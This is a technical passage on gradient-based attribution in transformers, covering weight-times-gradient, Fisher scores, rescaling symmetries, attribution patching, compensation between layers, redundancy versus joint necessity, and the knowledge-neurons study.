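If a single token has inputs 1 and 2, the neuron's row has weights 3 and −1, and the output gradient is 2, then the neuron's value is 1 and its score is 2. The gradients of the two weights are 2 and 4. Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives scores of 6 and −4, which add up to the neuron's score. Both weight scores are larger in magnitude than the neuron's score, and the weight with the larger gradient has the smaller of the two.

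The division adds information because it shows which incoming connections supplied the neuron's value, but it can't correct an error in the neuron's score. If the neuron is in a flat region of the function, $g$ is zero, so every weight in its row scores zero on that prompt.

The size of a layer also affects the scores. Tanaka and colleagues proved that, in a feed-forward network of ReLU neurons, the scores of the weights leading into a neuron add up to the same total as the scores of the weights leading out. If there are no biases, every fully connected layer has the same total. With a total of 10 per layer, the average score is 0.01 in a layer of 1,000 weights and 0.0001 in a layer of 100,000. In untrained image networks, pruning methods based on such scores cut the largest layer most heavily, and at high compression they deleted all of it while leaving weights in other layers. The theorem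 doesn't cover a whole transformer, because softmax and smooth activation functions break its assumptions, but similar equalities hold for some pairs of matrices inside one.

Fisher information is another common weight score. It averages the squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\text{Fisher}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(a \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

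The strict Fisher score uses answers sampled from the model's own predictions, while the "empirical" version uses the correct answers from a dataset. Half the Fisher score times $\delta^2$ approximates how far the model's predictions shift when the weight changes by a small amount $\delta$. Squaring the gradients removes their sign, so the score can't distinguish a weight that helps from one that interferes.

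### Averaging over prompts

To score a weight for a skill, researchers have to combine its scores on many prompts. If a weight adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer on one prompt and subtracts 2 on another, its scores average to zero unless researchers take absolute values first. Neither the plain average nor the average of absolute values shows what removing the weight would do to accuracy. On the first prompt, removing it would make the model answer wrongly if the correct answer had led its nearest rival by 1, but not if it had led by 5.

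The signed mean also takes the least compute. One backward pass over a batch of prompts returns the sum of their gradients, in which positive and negative values have already cancelled. To use absolute values or squares, researchers need each prompt's gradient separately.

Cancellation becomes severe if $F$ is the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. At a minimum of the average loss, the average gradient is zero for every weight. Language models stop short of an exact minimum and usually go through further training afterwards, so the average gradient is small rather than zero, but its size is still little evidence of how much the model depends on a weight. Suppose the loss is $(w - 3)^2$ and the weight is at its best value, 3. The gradient is zero, so weight-times-gradient is zero, but deleting the weight would raise the loss by 9. The second derivative is 2, and multiplying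 half of it by the squared weight gives the correct increase, $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 3^2 = 9$. Optimal Brain Damage, an early pruning method, uses second derivatives of this kind.

Averaging over addition prompts alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose addition makes up 1% of the training data and the model is at a minimum. Then

$$0.01\, g_{\text{add}} + 0.99\, g_{\text{rest}} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_{\text{add}} = -99\, g_{\text{rest}}$$

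A large average gradient on addition means that addition and the rest of the data pull the weight in opposite directions. A weight that both need scores zero if it already has the best value for both. Differentiating a logit avoids this problem, since training doesn't push the gradient of a logit towards zero.

Squared gradients don't cancel, but they give prompts very unequal influence. The derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the answer's probability. Its square is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.99, so the first prompt counts 2,500 times as much as the second, other things being equal. The empirical Fisher score for a skill the model performs well may therefore come mostly from the few prompts where it performs badly.

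### Different weights, same function

Many recent language models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU. Each neuron has three weight vectors: a gate vector, an up-projection row and a down-projection column. The neuron multiplies a nonlinear function of the gate's value by the up-projection's value, and the down-projection column carries the product back to the residual stream:

$$\text{output}_j = W_{\text{down},j} \cdot \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate},j}\, x) \cdot (W_{\text{up},j}\, x)$$

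Multiplying a neuron's up-projection row by $c$ and dividing its down-projection column by $c$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged for every input, but it divides the row's gradient by $c$ and multiplies the column's gradient by $c$. Weight-times-gradient doesn't change, because the two factors of $c$ cancel. This argument requires the output to be linear in the up-projection. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that it fails for an ungated MLP with the GELU activation function, because scaling GELU's input doesn't scale its output in proportion.

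Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves how much freedom this leaves. Let $a$ and $b$ be the squared gradient norms of the two halves of such a pair. After rescaling, the combined squared norm is

$$S(c)^2 = a c^2 + \frac{b}{c^2}$$

which has a lower limit of $2\sqrt{ab}$ but no upper limit. If every component has its own $c$ and non-zero gradients, someone can produce any ranking of the components by raw gradient without altering a single prediction. Attention heads allow the same rescaling between their query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, and between their value and output matrices, which determine what it copies.

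Kim tested the effects of rescaling on trained models, after checking that each rescaled model still gave the same outputs. In 66 tests on the attention layers of text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. The worst case was a film review classifier from which Kim pruned 22 attention heads chosen by raw gradient. Rescaling changed four of the 22 choices, and accuracy after pruning was 50.9% with one set and 94.8% with the other. In TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the median overlap between the top-ranked MLP neurons before and after rescaling was 0.35.

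These figures depend on rescalings that Kim chose. In eight public models, the factors needed to give paired matrices equal norms lay between 0.84 and 1.08, so training had left the matrices fairly close to balanced. But even mild rescaling produced a gap of 18 percentage points in one pruning test, and some model-compression tools routinely rescale pairs of matrices.

Weight-times-gradient has a problem of its own in attention heads. A head's value matrix $W_V$ turns each token's vector into a shorter one, and its output matrix $W_O$ turns the weighted average of these back into a full-length vector. Nothing nonlinear acts on the channels of the short vector. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) and *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) both show that an invertible matrix $R$ can therefore mix the channels, as long as the output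 matrix undoes the mixing:

$$(W_V R)(R^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O$$

Only the product affects what the model computes. With 128 channels, $R$ has 16,384 freely adjustable entries for each head that has its own value matrix.

Suppose there are two channels, the value weights from one input coordinate are (1, 1), and their gradients are (3, 1), so the scores are 3 and 1. Rotating the channels by 45 degrees turns the weights into $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and the gradients into $(2\sqrt{2}, -\sqrt{2})$, so the scores become 4 and 0. The total is still 4, but the second weight's share of it has fallen from a quarter to zero.

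Scaling $W_V$ up and $W_O$ down by the same factor never changes the output, so the weight-times-gradient scores of the two matrices must have equal sums. In some models, four heads share one value matrix while each has its own output matrix. The shared matrix's scores then have the same sum as those of the four output matrices together, but there are a quarter as many of them, so their signed average is four times as large. The architecture sets this ratio, regardless of what the heads do.

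A further symmetry involves the whole network. It is exact under these assumptions:

- The model has no bias terms, and any position vectors it adds to the stream count as embeddings.
- It normalises the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer and again before the final matrix.
- The normalisation divides by the vector's exact size, without the small constant that real models add to avoid dividing by zero.
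- The embedding matrix and the final matrix are separate ("untied").

Multiply the embeddings, every head's output matrix and every down-projection by $c$. The residual stream is then $c$ times as large everywhere, but normalisation removes the factor before any layer reads it, so the output stays the same. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

$$\sum_{\theta \,\in\, \text{embeddings},\, W_O,\, W_{\text{down}}} \theta \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = 0$$

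These weights write everything in the residual stream, yet their scores add up to zero on every prompt, so the total can't represent what the set contributes. Kim left this kind of scaling out of the tests because the small constant makes it only approximate in real models.

| Change that leaves the output intact | Raw gradient of one weight | Weight-times-gradient of one weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale a gated neuron's up and down vectors | Changes | Stays the same |
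| Mix a head's value channels | Changes | Changes |
| Rescale everything that writes to the residual stream | Changes | Stays the same, and the set sums to zero |

### Does a fixed checkpoint settle the matter?

Researchers usually study one checkpoint, a saved set of parameter values, and don't rescale it during the analysis. For that checkpoint, the question of which weights would break addition if set to zero has a definite answer, so equivalent models seem irrelevant.

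This reply works for weight-times-gradient. When a rotation changes a value weight's score from 3 to 4, it also changes the effect of deleting that weight, because the deletion now removes a different piece of the function, so the score should change. The reply doesn't work for the raw gradient, because the gradient of a neuron's up-projection row depends on $c$, while deleting the row has the same effect whatever the value of $c$. The gradient alone is therefore a poor estimate of what the row contributes.

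Even where the reply works, the list of important value weights depends on which version of the model is used. An equally valid version would compute the same function with different weights and have a different list, so the function alone does not determine which individual value weights are important.

Larger units are more stable. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so mixing neurons generally changes the output, and only reordering them or rescaling their vectors can leave it unchanged. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) scores whole rows of weights, such as a neuron's gate vector, because rows are "usually a privileged basis", meaning a set of directions that the architecture singles out. The case for rows is weaker in a value matrix, where each row feeds one of the channels that $R$ can mix, so the smallest stable unit there is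 the head's combined product $W_V W_O$.

Kim also tested two repairs. One equalises the norms of paired matrices before taking gradients, and the other multiplies each block's gradient norm by its weight norm. Each repair selected the same heads before and after rescaling in all 66 attention tests. This consistency does not show that the selection is accurate, and Kim notes that pruning those heads can still damage the model.

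### What is a model without its weights?

Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and the obvious choice for a weight is zero. Shrinking all the parameters together gives

$$\text{IG}_i(\theta) = \theta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\, d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$, every logit is zero, so the model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability and has lost all its skills, including addition. By completeness, the scores add up to the entire logit of the correct answer, so they include credit for reading the digits, recognising the question and predicting that a number comes next, as well as for the addition itself. A better baseline would be a model that lacks only the skill, but such a model rarely exists. For a trained-in behaviour, Arora and colleagues use a checkpoint of the same model from before its final training as the baseline.

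The integral also averages gradients from models along the path that nobody trained and that may be unable to add. Suppose every matrix has half its normal strength and the normalisation layers are unchanged. In the first layer, the query-key product falls to a quarter, so attention spreads more evenly over the tokens. The value-output product also falls to a quarter, while the embeddings fall only to a half. Relative to the embeddings, the heads' outputs are therefore half their normal size, and the outputs of gated neurons with wide-open gates are only about a quarter of theirs. Later layers receive this altered stream and distort it further.

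Deleting weights one at a time doesn't avoid the difficulty. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that parameters are seldom zero in a trained model, so zeroing them can put the model in an unfamiliar state, just as zeroing activations can. Patching in an activation from another prompt reduces this risk, but Hanna and colleagues knew of no equivalent for parameters. A weight has the same value on every prompt, so another prompt can't supply a different one.

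### The cost of one score per weight

A model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 billion scores. At 32 bits each, they take up 32 GB, twice as much as the model at the usual 16 bits per weight. Keeping separate scores for 1,000 prompts would take 32 TB. A running total of absolute or squared values needs only 32 GB, but each prompt's gradient must be converted to absolute or squared values before it is combined with the others.

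Running integrated gradients with 50 steps on 1,000 prompts takes 50,000 backward passes, one per prompt at each step, through rescaled copies of the model. To avoid this computation, researchers tend to use a single gradient and keep its signs, but this version is the most vulnerable to saturation and to cancellation between prompts.

Neuron scores take much less storage than weight scores. A network with 320,000 neurons needs 1.3 MB per token position. The linear-layer identity gives the total score of each row of weights from the activations and their gradients, without computing a gradient for any weight. Scoring every weight separately adds only how that total is divided within the row, and the division is less stable than the total. Kim cites a compression method that rotates the residual stream without changing the model's output. Such a rotation changes the scores of individual weights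 in an up-projection row but not the row's total.

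## Why can a part with a large gradient be dispensable and one with a small gradient essential?

A gradient describes how the output responds to a tiny change in a part of the network, but removing the part is a large change. A network can be sensitive to small changes in a part and work almost as well without it, or be insensitive to small changes and fail without it. A neuron's score can therefore be a poor predictor of what happens when researchers remove the neuron, even if the score doesn't depend on how the weights are written. Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) draw the same distinction between sensitivity and importance in *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?*, and report experiments in which gradients did not reliably find the important features.

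### Redundancy and joint necessity get the same score

Take two functions of two parts, $a$ and $b$:

$$f(a,b) = \min(1,\, a+b) \qquad\qquad g(a,b) = ab$$

Suppose a part has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. Both functions output 1 with both parts present and 0 with both absent. With only one part present, $f$ still outputs 1, but $g$ does not.

The function $f$ is the saturated two-input network from earlier, where both gradients are 0 and removing either part alone does not change the output. In $g$, the gradient with respect to $a$ equals $b$, which is 1, and removing either part reduces the output to 0.

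Integrated gradients gave each part of $f$ a score of 0.5. For $g$, the gradient with respect to $a$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so it also averages 0.5. Every part of both functions gets the same score, so nobody could tell from the scores which function has a spare part.

Integrated gradients gives each part the same score in $f$ and $g$ because it splits the interaction between the parts equally. In $f$, either part alone raises the output by 1, but both together also raise it by only 1, so the interaction is $1 - 2 = -1$. In $g$, neither part alone raises the output, but both together raise it by 1, so the interaction is $+1$. Each part's score is its separate effect plus half the interaction, which is $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ in $f$ and $0 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ in $g$. The sign of the interaction distinguishes redundancy from joint necessity, but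 a single score per part can't show it.

The plain gradient does better here, since in both functions it matches the effect of removing one part. It fails when one part is a slightly weaker backup for another. Let the output be $\max(a, b)$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.99$. A small change in $a$ changes the output by the same amount, so $a$ has a gradient of 1. But removing $a$ lowers the output by only 0.01, because the output is then $b$. The opposite error, a gradient of zero for an indispensable part, occurs with the single saturated input described earlier.

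| | $\min(1, a+b)$, both 1 | $ab$, both 1 | $\max(a,b)$, 1 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop on removing $a$ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Drop on removing $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop on removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for $a$, $b$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

All of these patterns have counterparts in transformers.

### Attribution patching and the parts it misses

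Attribution patching is a fast estimate of activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, start with a prompt such as "City: Barcelona, Country:", which the model should complete with "Spain", and a contrasting prompt about Beijing. Instead of patching in a neuron's value from the Beijing prompt and rerunning the model, attribution patching multiplies the difference between the neuron's values on the two prompts by a gradient:

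$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n_{\text{contrast}} - n_{\text{original}}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L$ measures the model's behaviour, in this case as the negative log-probability of the right answer. Apart from its sign, the formula is input-times-gradient with the contrasting prompt as the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every part of the model. Patching each neuron value separately would take 2.7 billion passes for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B.

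Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which parts to patch first. If an estimate is too high, the researcher wastes one pass but discovers the error. If it is far too low, the researcher may never patch the part. Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on these false negatives, and found two common sources of them in open models from the Pythia family with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

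One source is the softmax function in attention, which turns a head's attention scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. If a position's score is 8 units above the point where its weight would be one half, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is about 0.0003. If the value from the contrasting prompt then lowers the score by 10 units, the weight falls to 0.12. The gradient predicts a fall of about 0.003, which is roughly 260 times too small.

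Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly with the swapped query or key (the vectors whose dot product gives the score). They use the gradient only for the part of the network after the softmax. The correction takes less compute than two forward passes. On the city prompts with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, it removed most of the serious false negatives among attention parts.

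The other source is cancellation between a neuron's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through changes in what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the correct value.

To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues use a correction called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that the original method had underrated most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect.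 The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain why it was underrated, but opposing indirect effects might.

Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP\*. Even the uncorrected method found the most influential parts with fewer passes than any of the alternatives, which included patching random subsets or fixed blocks of parts. Cancellation also depended heavily on the pair of prompts, so GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many pairs. They recommend the uncorrected method for studying neurons over many prompts. That is encouraging for anyone studying a skill, but their larger prompt sets covered only two narrow behaviours: naming the person who receives something, and choosing between "a" and "an". They compared rankings, not effect sizes, and their reference was the effect of patching one part at a time. They acknowledge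 that this reference can understate a part's role if later components compensate for the change.

### Later layers that compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, they compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the logit of the model's answer if every other layer's output stays the same. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond.

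For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers that normally push the leading answer's logit down also did so less after the replacement. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

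Researchers had suspected that this behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards having backups. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break parts of the network, which would also reward backups.

They did not compute gradients, and the compensation's effect on gradient scores depends on when it begins. Suppose a layer adds 10 to the correct logit and later layers make up 70% of any loss, however small. A small change then has 30% of its direct effect, so the gradient predicts that removing the layer will lower the logit by 3, and it does. The gradient and ablation agree, and both are far below the direct effect of 10. Now suppose the later layers respond only after the first layer has lost more than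 half of its output. Small changes then have their full direct effect, so the gradient predicts a drop of 10, but removal still lowers the logit by only 3. The layer has a large gradient and is mostly dispensable, like $a$ in the example with the maximum.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, provide some evidence that compensation is often gradual. Without removing anything from the models, they compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

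Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution by factors from zero to two. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer's output even pointed in the missing direction, most strongly in the early layers. The gradient can capture a response that grows steadily from the smallest change, because the backward pass also runs through the later layers.

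They also estimated how strongly the next layer responds to a small change in a given direction. If its response along that direction is $\lambda$ times the change, a change of size 1 leaves $1 + \lambda$ in the residual stream. For the fifty strongest directions in a layer's output, the values of $\lambda$ clustered around −1 and 0.5 wherever the correction was active. A change in one of these directions therefore either vanishes after one layer or grows by half.

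A change that the next layer removes may still matter, because that layer can use the information before removing it. The gradient for the earlier layer then includes two large terms that cancel, plus the smaller effect of how the next layer used the information. Small errors in the large terms can outweigh that effect, as in the cancellations Kramár and colleagues describe. Patrawala and colleagues did not calculate attribution scores, so they don't show how often this happens. But they found more corrections on numbers, dates and punctuation than on ordinary words, so a study of arithmetic would probably encounter many corrections.

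### Two copies of the same information in one attention head

Compensation can also occur within a single attention head. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If the experimenter removes the first position's attention score, softmax moves that weight to the second position, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. The output drops to 0 only if the experimenter removes both scores.

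The gradient has the same blind spot. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of the output logit $z$ with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the raw score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k\, g_k\Big)$$

The sum is the attention-weighted average of $g$ over all positions. A position therefore gets a large gradient only if the effect of its information differs from the average. In the example, $g$ is 1 at both attended positions and the average is 1, so both gradients are exactly zero. Every query or key component that helped produce those scores therefore also gets a zero gradient through them. Recomputing the softmax exactly, as AtP\* does, can't help, because changing either score alone has no effect.

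To see whether trained models behave this way, Edin and colleagues looked for heads in which several positions contributed substantially. They removed the two largest attention scores separately and together. Removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects. They measured the effects at the head, without running the rest of the network, so that compensation by later layers couldn't influence the result.

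Their remedy is called gradient interaction modifications, or GIM. It leaves the model's predictions alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

- **Softer attention.** It computes the softmax gradient as if the raw scores had been divided by 2, which spreads the weights more evenly.
- **Fixed normalisation.** It treats the factor that rescales the residual stream before each layer as a constant, because that factor can also offset the loss of a part.
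- **Halved products.** It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two computed quantities together, such as a query and a key.

Softening attention increases the gradient by giving more weight to positions with different information. Suppose the raw scores are 4, 4 and 0, and the values are again 1, 1 and 0. The ordinary gradient for the first score is 0.0045. Dividing all the scores by 2 raises it to about 0.015, more than three times as large.

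Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models from the Gemma-2, LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and on six datasets that included yes-or-no questions, fact-checking and film reviews. They removed input tokens in order of score and averaged the resulting fall in the output as a share of its original value. On the yes-or-no questions with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the average fall was 0.18 for input-times-gradient, 0.20 for integrated gradients and 0.69 for GIM. But GIM did worse than integrated gradients for Gemma-2 2B on one fact-checking dataset, scoring 0.42 against 0.47.

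Those results are for input tokens. Inside LLaMA-3.2 1B, GIM was clearly better than the other gradient methods in the early layers, but integrated gradients was slightly better in the middle and late ones. It is unclear how much of GIM's advantage comes from dealing with redundant attention. Fixed normalisation and halved products already improved the scores substantially in all seven models. Softer attention improved them further in most models but sometimes made them worse for Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues say they can't establish that the improvement comes from correcting for compensation.

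GIM's changes also move the scores away from the effect of a single removal and towards shared credit. Halving the gradient of $ab$ gives each part 0.5, the same score that integrated gradients gives, although removing either part destroys the whole output. Softer attention raises the score of a position whose removal would change nothing. Edin and colleagues defend this with an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers fire fatal shots at the same moment. Both soldiers are responsible, even though neither shot was necessary. Edin and colleagues would give no credit to a backup that starts working only after something else has failed. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but someone who wants to know which single part a model can't do without needs the score that GIM replaces.

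### A test on small transformers

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Donald Ye, 2026) compared gradients with ablation in transformers small enough to test every part. Each model had 4 layers, and each layer had 4 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained some models to reverse a list of numbers and others to sort one, using lists of 3 to 7 numbers and up to ten random starting points for each model. Ye then tested them on lists of 8 to 11 numbers, where they made more mistakes.

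The gradient score was the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. Ye ranked components by this score and by how much accuracy fell when he replaced a component's output with its average. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 between training runs. Setting outputs to zero instead gave similar averages, 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of ablation doesn't explain the gap.

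Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and a "Hidden Hero" if it ranks at least six places lower. In the sorting models, Bloats were most common among heads in the second layer, and Heroes among heads in the last. The average gradient was more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last, so a head's layer may have affected its rank regardless of what the head did.

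Next, Ye removed two components of each kind together:

| Average fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Reversal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Removing low-gradient components (Heroes) | 36.4 | 13.9 |
| Removing high-gradient components (Bloats) | 10.1 | 25.4 |

The reversal result is weaker support than it looks for the claim that gradients overlook the essential parts. Ye classified the components partly by their ablation results, so some of the damage from removing Heroes was built into the definition. On sorting, where the correlation with ablation was much weaker, removing the high-gradient components did more damage on average, though the results varied widely between runs. In the abstract, Ye describes the high-gradient components as having "negligible functional impact", which is true only when they are removed one at a time.

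Ye's explanation is that the high-gradient components back each other up. In a separate comparison on sorting, removing one of them lowered the score by 3.1 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8. He describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. But 14 is the joint drop divided by the average single drop, and additive effects would predict a joint drop equal to the sum of the single drops. Ye doesn't state how many components he removed together. The sorting models had about 3.5 high-gradient heads each. If he removed that many, the single drops would add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times as large.

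A fourfold excess would still be good evidence of redundancy, but the runs differed greatly. In one, removing a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them all lowered it by 14, less than twice the average single drop. In another, removing any one component did no harm on average, but removing them all cut accuracy from 73% to zero.

Redundancy alone also doesn't explain why these components had large gradients. Two interchangeable parts of a saturated function, such as $\min(1, a+b)$, have gradients of zero. Ye tested the models on lists that they often got wrong, and the loss gradient is large where changing the weights would alter those errors. A large gradient may therefore reflect how much a component could still improve, as well as how much the model relies on it. Ye's score is also the raw weight gradient, which Kim showed can change while the model's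 predictions stay the same.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* is a single-author preprint on two toy tasks. Ye did not test integrated gradients or a pretrained language model. His results show that the size of a weight gradient can poorly predict the effect of ablation even in a tiny network, but they don't show how common the problem is in large models.

### Ablation misses redundant parts too

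Ye's joint removals show that ablation has a weakness too. If removing any one of several components does no harm, ablating them one at a time makes them all seem unimportant. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that every method based on single interventions has this problem, and borrows an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. Either throw alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause.

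If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's is only a backup. The backup attention layers in the Hydra effect play the same role as Billy's rock, and researchers can find them by removing the active part and testing the rest again. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because no single removal shows researchers where to start. In the earlier example of a network with 320,000 neurons, testing every pair would take about 51 billion passes for a single prompt.

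It isn't clear how often this happens. Mueller notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated fully interchangeable simultaneous causes in a large language model. Parts with similar functions usually each add something to the output, so removing one has a measurable effect. Edin and colleagues' paired removals come closer to demonstrating such causes, but only inside individual attention heads.

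Patching in both directions catches some of the missed cases without testing pairs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) contrasts an AND gate, whose output needs both inputs, with an OR gate, which needs only one. Of the earlier functions, $ab$ behaves like the AND gate and $\min(1, a+b)$ like the OR gate. Corrupting one input at a time in the intact run ("noising") reveals both inputs of the AND gate but neither input of the OR gate. Restoring one input at a time in the corrupted run ("denoising") does the reverse.

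*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradient estimates follow the same pattern, and proposes running both the noising and denoising versions and comparing the results. Connections that only noising detects belong to AND gates, those that only denoising detects belong to OR gates, and those that both detect have effects that add up. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adopts the same classification.

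Two backward passes, one with both parts absent and one with both present, can distinguish redundancy from joint necessity. Between the first pass and the second, the gradient for each part goes from 1 to 0 if the parts are redundant, as in $\min(1, a+b)$, and from 0 to 1 if they are jointly necessary, as in $ab$. Integrated gradients computes gradients along the whole path between these two states but keeps only their average, which is the same for both functions.

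Averaging gradients along the path does have an advantage when a function needs any two of three parts. Noising removes one part from the full set, which leaves two, so the output stays at 1. Denoising restores one part to an empty set, so the output stays at 0. Both methods therefore miss all three parts. A smooth function with this behaviour is $ab + bc + ca - 2abc$. Its gradients are zero at both ends of the path but positive in between, so integrated gradients gives each part a score of one third.

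Even if we knew all the interactions, we might not be able to single out one set of parts. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest set of connections that preserves a behaviour includes only one input from each OR gate, while the smallest set whose removal destroys it includes all of them. In $\min(1, a+b)$, either part alone is enough, so even perfectly accurate scores couldn't identify one of them as the part the function depends on.

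## Did integrated gradients find the neurons that store facts?

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known search of this kind, and it seemed to succeed. It used integrated gradients to look for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, and reported about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. The paper helped establish a theory that MLP layers store facts and look them up much as a database does. Later tests, mostly on other models, have been much less encouraging.

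### The search procedure

A fact here is a triple such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). Dai and colleagues used 27,738 facts about 34 relations from ParaRel, a dataset with an average of 8.63 wordings for each relation. Their search had four steps:

1. Write out the fact in every available wording and leave the answer blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___".
2. On each prompt, give every MLP neuron at the position of the blank an integrated-gradients score for the probability of the correct answer, with an activation of zero as the baseline.
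3. Keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt.
4. Of these, keep only the neurons that pass step 3 on more than 70% of the prompts.

The last step should remove neurons that respond to grammar or word choice, because these change between paraphrases while the fact stays the same.

Step 2 uses the version of integrated gradients described earlier that keeps the prompt fixed and scales a neuron's activation up from zero, here in 20 steps. Taken literally, Dai and colleagues' formula scales one neuron at a time, so ablating that neuron would give the same number. But BERT has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and scoring each one separately on nine prompts would take 6.6 million gradient computations. They report 13.3 seconds per fact, so they presumably scaled many neurons together.

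"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. This is weak evidence that facts are concentrated in a few neurons, because the paper adjusted the threshold for selecting neurons, initially 70%, for each relation until the average number per fact fell between two and five.

### Suppressing, erasing and rewriting

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Dai and colleagues also repeated the search using each neuron's activation as its score. Manipulating the neurons found this way changed the probability by less than 2% in both tests, so integrated gradients was much better at finding neurons that affect the answer.

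The result is weaker evidence that the neurons are necessary. The 29% drop is relative, so an answer with a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 and could easily remain BERT's first choice. The neurons contribute to the answer, but the answer keeps most of its probability without them.

The small overlap between facts is better evidence of specificity. Two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average, and two with the same relation shared 1.23. Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among each relation's facts. They measured the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between.

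| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1450.0 | 2996.0 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2279.0 | 5202.0 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | +10.1% |

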